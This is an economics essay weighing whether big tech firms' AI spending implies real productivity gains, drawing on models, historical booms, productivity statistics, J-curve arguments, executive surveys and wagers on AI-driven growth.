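Investors may not be exaggerating. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 assume that the five companies know what they are doing and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify their spending.

In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants rises in proportion to its productivity. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment wearing out at 25% a year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion. Let *m* be the factor by which productivity rose. Then

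*2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]*

The first term in the brackets is the cost of replacing old equipment in the first year, the second is the cost of expansion, and the third is the cost of replacing the enlarged stock as it wears out over the next three years. The solution is about 2.7, so AI must have made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. More than half of the spending is on replacement.

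The sector produced about 3% of GDP before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds a little over 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
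| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The three outcomes average about 26%, but the 50% represents complete uncertainty and is not based on data. With a 10% chance in each year instead, the average would be 8.5%. The spending figures therefore support only the first row, and only if the firms are right.

The 2.7 figure does not depend much on the details. It would be 2.4 if the firms spent no more in 2027 than in 2026. If investors had become willing to accept a return of 10% instead of 15%, that would explain some of the spending and lower the figure to 2.2. Higher prices also explain some of the spending, since Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have become more expensive.

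The assumption that firms invest rationally is much weaker. A company may build because it expects to win most of the market, and five companies cannot all do that. Wachter and Wachter try to answer this objection by repeating the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gains range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. It is hard to believe that the same technology helped Oracle three times as much as Amazon, so the figures make more sense as a measure of each company's ambition.

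Revenue gives a separate check. At the model's assumed 25% rate of wear and 15% return, the extra $1,050 billion or so of equipment must bring in about $420 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, before costs. Other companies also earn money from AI, and revenue is growing fast, so the gap could close, but for now the investment depends on future income.

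The Wachters' method also could not detect a bubble like the one in Caballero's model, where a false belief causes investment to surge. Someone who applied the method there would infer a leap in productivity that never happened. The Wachters use share prices to estimate growth after 2030, but this does not help because the same optimism drives both prices and investment. They accept that if the gains fail to appear, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

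### Railways and the dot-com boom

Earlier investors made this mistake about technologies that were genuinely useful.

| Boom | Investment | Bust | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of GDP in 1847 | Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value, 1845–1850 | The network kept growing |
| American railways, early 1870s | About 7,500 miles of track built in 1872 | About 1,600 miles built in 1875 | The network more than doubled by 1890 |
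| Telecoms and the internet, late 1990s | Telecoms investment of about 1.5% of GDP at its peak | Nasdaq share index down 78%, 2000–2002; business investment down about 9% | Output per hour grew more than 3% a year until 2005 |

The busts differed greatly in severity. In 1873 the bank of Jay Cooke, which had lent heavily to a railway, failed, setting off a financial panic. The NBER dates the contraction that followed from October 1873 to March 1879, the longest it has recorded, though the economist Joseph Davis estimated from industrial output that it lasted about two years. The 2001 recession lasted eight months and output barely fell, although unemployment rose from 4.3% to 6.3% over two years. Shareholders bore most of the losses from the dot-com crash, and banks survived it. In 2026, AI companies are relying less on their own cash and more on borrowing, which makes their boom look a little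 more like the railway boom.

Neither bust stopped the technology from spreading. American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, and income per person rose 2.8 times between 1850 and 1910. Railways were only one cause of that rise. Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that the United States would have been less than 5% poorer in 1890 without them. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg have since estimated that productivity would have been about a quarter lower. More than a century later, economists still disagree by a factor of five about how much railways mattered.

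Data centres may leave less behind than railways did. About 63% of America's peak track mileage eventually went out of use, but mostly decades after the boom, when cars and lorries took the traffic. Fibre-optic cable that telecoms firms laid in the 1990s sat unused for years and then carried cheap internet traffic. AI chips wear out or become obsolete in about four years. If 25% of the remaining computing equipment were lost each year, 58% would be gone three years after companies stopped buying, although the buildings and power connections would remain. A bust could also be shorter, because the surplus would disappear quickly and firms would soon need to buy again.

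### When do economists expect the next recession?

The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School regularly survey academic economists about the American economy. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Survey 21* (2026), respondents give the probability that the next recession, as defined by the NBER, will start in each of several periods, and 47 people answered in June. In the December 2026 edition, respondents saw little risk of falling output in the near future. Econbrowser reports that they most commonly expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later and saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause.

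Economists could choose "2029 or later" without believing that the AI boom is safe until then. That answer covers every year after 2028, while the others cover only short periods. Expansions have had about a one-in-six chance of ending each year, which implies a 69% chance that no recession will begin in the next two years, without considering AI. If the yearly chance were one in five, the figure would be 64%.

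Their answer about the cause is more informative, since they consider AI spending a bigger threat than the usual causes of recession. But economists have foreseen few past recessions, and the causes may be hard to separate. Econbrowser points out that AI spending could hardly collapse without a fall in the stock market, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the main share index. Most bank economists also expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two or three times in the next four months, which would make borrowing for data centres more expensive. If a recession followed, economists could blame the Federal Reserve, the stock market or AI, and each explanation would fit the same figures.

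## How long would it take to see AI's effect in the productivity figures?

American output per hour grew 2.1% in 2025, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, a summary of the official release. It grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. BLS puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (late 2007 to late 2019) and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but only at about its long-run average. Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the faster growth.

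### Two readings of the same figures

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists who find only small effects from AI so far, attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter would hardly have changed their argument, which rests partly on how little firms use AI. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of their paper, reports that more than 40% of American workers use AI at work but only about 10% use it every day. Estimates of the share of firms that use it range from about 20%, in a Census Bureau survey, to 78%, depending on the question's wording and the sample. Firms use it mostly in a few departments, such as IT and marketing, and relatively little in research.

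Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argued the opposite in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes his main evidence. Statisticians had cut their estimate of American job growth by about 403,000, while output had stayed strong. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4% a year.

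The jobs revision accounts for only about a fifth of that acceleration. The United States has roughly 159 million payroll jobs, so 403,000 fewer raises output per worker by about 0.25%, compared with the 1.3-point increase. The rest depended on strong output, including GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. BLS later put growth in nonfarm business output for that quarter at only 1.5%, but one weak quarter has little effect on the average for the whole year. The choice of measure may explain part of the gap between 2.7% and the official 2.1%. The official figure compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, whereas productivity in the fourth quarter was 2.5% higher than a year before.

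The timing of the pickup seems to fit an AI explanation better. *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten's note on the third quarter of 2025, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and puts growth since then at 2.7% a year. But hardly any firms were using chatbots for serious work in early 2023. Productivity also fell in 2022, one of its worst years since the war, so any average that starts at the end of that year includes a rebound.

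The best evidence for Brynjolfsson's view comes from the industry that uses AI most. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's growth was 6 points above its average of 7.7% since 2010. The sector produces roughly 5.5% of GDP, so the extra growth added about a third of a point to the national growth rate.

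That third of a point may not come from people working better with AI. The sector includes data centres, which produce a lot with very few workers, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody else works differently. The figure also covers only one year, in an industry whose growth was already fast and uneven.

### How many years of data would settle it?

Suppose that productivity growth varies randomly around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points a year, and that AI then raises the average by *d* points for good. After *T* years the average of the new figures has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √*T*. By the usual convention a rise stands out from chance when it is at least two standard errors, which gives

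*d = 2 × 1.5 ÷ √T, so T = (3 ÷ d)²*

The 1.5-point figure is close to the standard deviation of BLS's yearly growth rates from 1949 to 2025, though a little of that measured variation comes from changes in the trend. The table applies the formula to several estimates of AI's effect. Its last column assumes that economists estimate the old average from the 17 years from 2006 to 2022, instead of knowing it exactly.

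| Rise in yearly growth (points) | Example | Years needed, old average known | Years needed, old average estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu's forecast, for TFP | 1,837 | Never |
| 0.5 | Executives in four countries | 36 | Never |
| 0.75 | American executives | 16 | About 270 |
| 1.1 | Aghion and Bunel, for labour productivity | 7 | 13 |
| 1.8 | Anthropic's chief economist | 2.8 | 3.3 |
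| 2.1 | Roughly what Americans' answers to Anthropic's survey imply | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A rise of less than 0.73 points would never pass the test, however long it lasted. The old average is estimated from seventeen years of data, which leaves a standard error of 0.36 points that later data cannot reduce. The test requires a rise of two standard errors, so its threshold is always at least 0.73 points.

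Even these figures are optimistic, because after *T* years the test has only an even chance of detecting the rise. An 80% chance takes about twice as long, so detecting a rise of 1.1 points would take around 15 years even if the old average were known. The 1990s acceleration of about 1.7 points provides a rough check. For a rise of that size, the formula gives three years for an even chance of detection and six for an 80% chance. Forecasters took about five years to recognise it.

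The volatility of productivity growth matters more than any of this. In the calm years from 2011 to 2019, its standard deviation was about 0.6 points, and with that much variation a half-point rise would take six years to detect. Since 2020 the standard deviation has been above 2 points, and detecting the same rise would take more than 60 years. Nobody knows which period the 2030s will resemble.

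AI's effect will probably also build up gradually, whereas the formula assumes it arrives all at once. If AI added 0.2 points to growth in its first year, 0.4 in its second, and so on, the average boost would reach two standard errors only after nine years, when AI would already be adding 1.8 points to annual growth.

The present acceleration fails the same test. Productivity growth has been 0.8 percentage points higher since the end of 2019 than in the previous cycle, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

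Economists can get more evidence from the same few years by comparing industries that use AI a lot with those that use it little. Highfill and Samuels (2026) tried this with official data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the result was less robust in other versions of the model. They also had to measure AI indirectly because the national accounts have no separate line for it.

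### Working harder looks like better technology

When orders pick up, firms first get more out of the staff and machines they already have. Factories add shifts and office workers skip breaks. Output rises faster than recorded hours and capital, so measured TFP rises even though technology hasn't improved. In a slump, measured TFP falls because firms keep skilled people on the payroll with too little to do.

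John Fernald, formerly of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, produces a TFP series that removes this effect:

*adjusted TFP growth = measured TFP growth − growth in utilisation*

Economists can't directly observe utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use their workers and machines, so Fernald infers it from the length of the working week. A firm that wants more from its workforce usually extends hours and speeds up the work at the same time, so a rise in hours per worker suggests that effort and machine use have risen too. If measured TFP grows 1.5% and utilisation rises 1%, technology accounts for the remaining 0.5 percentage points.

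The adjusted series gives little support to the idea of an AI boom. It grew 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That figure covers TFP growth from all causes, and its resemblance to Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year from AI is a coincidence. Luck also finds that slower growth in labour is enough to explain the whole measured pickup in TFP.

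Brynjolfsson and Luck both describe an economy that produces more with hardly any extra labour. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% and hours worked grew 0.2%. Brynjolfsson considers such a gap the hallmark of productivity growth. Luck thinks it could be a temporary adjustment, in which firms have stopped hiring and are getting more work out of their existing staff. People cannot work harder every year, so a gain from extra effort should fade, or reverse when firms start hiring again, while a gain from technology should last.

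The 0.07% figure deserves only moderate weight. It covers four quarters, ends before the strong summer of 2026, and relies on the length of the working week, which is a crude guide to effort. If AI lets people finish their work sooner and go home, the method would treat their firm as running below capacity and overstate its technical progress.

### Revisions

Anyone looking for AI in the latest figures also has to allow for changes in the figures themselves.

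| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The first four rows are annual rates, which were revised by about 0.8 points on average, two up and two down. Quartz (2026) reports that the downward revision for the first quarter of 2026 came mainly from lower output and was larger than economists had expected. The bottom row compares the figure BLS published in November, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, with the one it published in December.

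Revising a single quarter has little effect on productivity growth averaged over several years, but some revisions do change the average. In March 2026, BLS used better payroll records to lower its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025, and left output unchanged. That raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, an increase about as large as some economists expect from AI.

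### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in a 2021 paper that a useful technology might at first make productivity look worse, because a general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment that statisticians do not count. Firms retrain staff, rewrite procedures and tidy up their data. BLS records the hours spent on this work, but the national accounts mostly leave out the value it produces, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Later the reorganised firms produce more, and statisticians record the whole gain as productivity growth because they never counted the reorganisation as capital. Plotted over time, the error first dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

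In an invented economy, people work 100 hours a year and each hour produces one unit of output. For three years, they spend three of those hours each year reorganising instead of producing. Each hour of reorganising adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Hours spent reorganising | Measured output | Measured growth | Output including the reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
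| 1 | 3 | 97 | −3.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 97.6 | +0.6% | 100.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 98.2 | +0.6% | 101.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 101.8 | +3.7% | 101.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 101.8 | 0 | 101.8 |

An economist who saw only the measured figures would wrongly report a recession in year 1 and a productivity miracle in year 4. Measured growth is about right in years 2 and 3, when the hidden investment is steady, because the error affects growth only while that investment is rising or falling.

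Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level once they counted the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software.

Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is now moving from the investment phase to the harvest phase. At a Harvard event in September 2026, Peter McCrory, chief economist of Anthropic, which sells AI models, placed it nearer the bottom of the curve. According to 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a Chinese report of the discussion, McCrory said that large firms get little from AI until they reorganise their data so that the models can use it, and that they are still in an expensive period of experimentation. He also estimated, from how long people's tasks take on Anthropic's systems, that current models could raise productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year.

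The J-curve is hard to test because it fits almost any figures. A supporter can attribute weak growth to firms investing and strong growth to that investment paying off. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that there may or may not be a J-curve for AI.

For the J-curve to hide a productivity gain of one point a year, uncounted investment would have to rise by 1% of GDP, or about $315 billion, every year. After three years it would be running at 3% of GDP, more than the country spends on data centres. Firms spending that much on reorganisation would presumably be using AI intensively, and surveys suggest that most are not. The J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a point a year at present, but it seems unlikely to hide a boom.

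### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts goods and services at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds nothing directly to household consumption. If someone stops paying a tutor $50 an hour and asks a chatbot instead, GDP falls by $50 an hour, even if the student learns just as much. Moll and Imas accept that, for this and other reasons, GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. Around half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, according to the summary by 金融界.

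In 2025, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the benefits that GDP misses by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They put the benefit to Americans in 2024 at about $97 billion beyond what users had paid, or about 0.3% of GDP. The benefit has surely grown since, but it would have to grow by a further 0.3% of GDP every year to be equivalent to 0.3 percentage points of annual growth. Most of it also concerns life at home. The estimate is a reason to think that AI has made people better off than GDP implies, but only a weak reason to think that it has made them more productive at work.

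### What firms report

Executives can see changes in their own companies that would take decades to confirm in national statistics. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

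The same people expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Spread evenly, these gains are about 0.5 and 0.75 points a year. If the Americans are right and the effect lasts, confirming it would take at least 16 years of national figures.

The survey gives good evidence that AI had changed little in most firms by the end of 2025. Its forecasts are weaker evidence, because executives who had seen no effect in three years were predicting one for the next three, just after a great deal of excited news coverage. Yotzov and colleagues also measured productivity as sales per employee, and a firm can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival without making the country as a whole more productive.

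American executives gave the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond a more optimistic account, reporting productivity gains already and expecting larger ones. However, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains they perceived were larger than those that could be measured. The improvements seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. That may explain part of the gap, since a better product can take years to increase a firm's sales. Managers may also overestimate what a new tool does for them.

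Companies have an incentive to sound enthusiastic, too. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls with investors.

Reports of large gains from AI are consistent with flat national figures. Goldman Sachs found a gain of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). If those two uses made up 2% of the economy's costs, a 30% saving would raise productivity by 0.6% in total. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which by the formula would take 225 years to detect.

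Central banks cannot wait that long, because they have to decide now whether fast growth will cause inflation. *The AI Moment?*, a speech by the president of the San Francisco Fed (Daly, 2026), recommends looking for early signs in the data and in conversations with businesses. So far, the conversations appear more informative than the data.

### A bet that a recovery cannot win

A few years ago Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon, an economist known for pessimism about new technology, $400 that productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year through the 2020s. Marketplace (2025) describes the wager as mostly reputational. Growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, so Brynjolfsson needed it to rise by more than 60%. Growth has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, so Gordon can now win only if it averages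 less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade.

If Brynjolfsson wins, the result will be weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity. The bet counts growth from any cause, and the decade includes the pandemic, a jump in productivity in 2020 and a rebound from the bad year of 2022.

Moll and MacAskill's bet, on whether American output per person will rise 15% within a year by the end of 2033, sets a much higher threshold. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms, guards against rebounds by measuring the rise from the highest level reached in any quarter up to a year earlier.

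Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and is back at 100 a year later. Growth over that year is 17.6%, but output per person is no higher than before the recession. A milder version of this happened in the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2021, GDP was about 12% higher than a year earlier but only about 2% higher than at the end of 2019.

History suggests that ordinary good luck would not be enough to win the bet either. The fastest postwar growth over four quarters came in the year to late 1950, when GDP rose about 13%. Part of that was recovery from the 1949 recession, and the population was also growing. Measured the way the bet requires, the rise was about 8%.

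If a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Once they settle the bet, later revisions will not reopen it. The margin looks wide enough, since the large revision to GDP in the third quarter of 2026 changed the level of output by only about a fifth of a percent. The population in the calculation includes only humans, even if statisticians one day decide to count AI systems.

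This test is so strict that it will miss almost everything economists expect. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects GDP to grow by 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That would be the strongest sustained growth since the 1990s, but Moll would still easily win the bet. By the formula, a rise of one or two percentage points in productivity growth would take two to nine years to detect, so it might show up in the official figures at about the time the bet expires.
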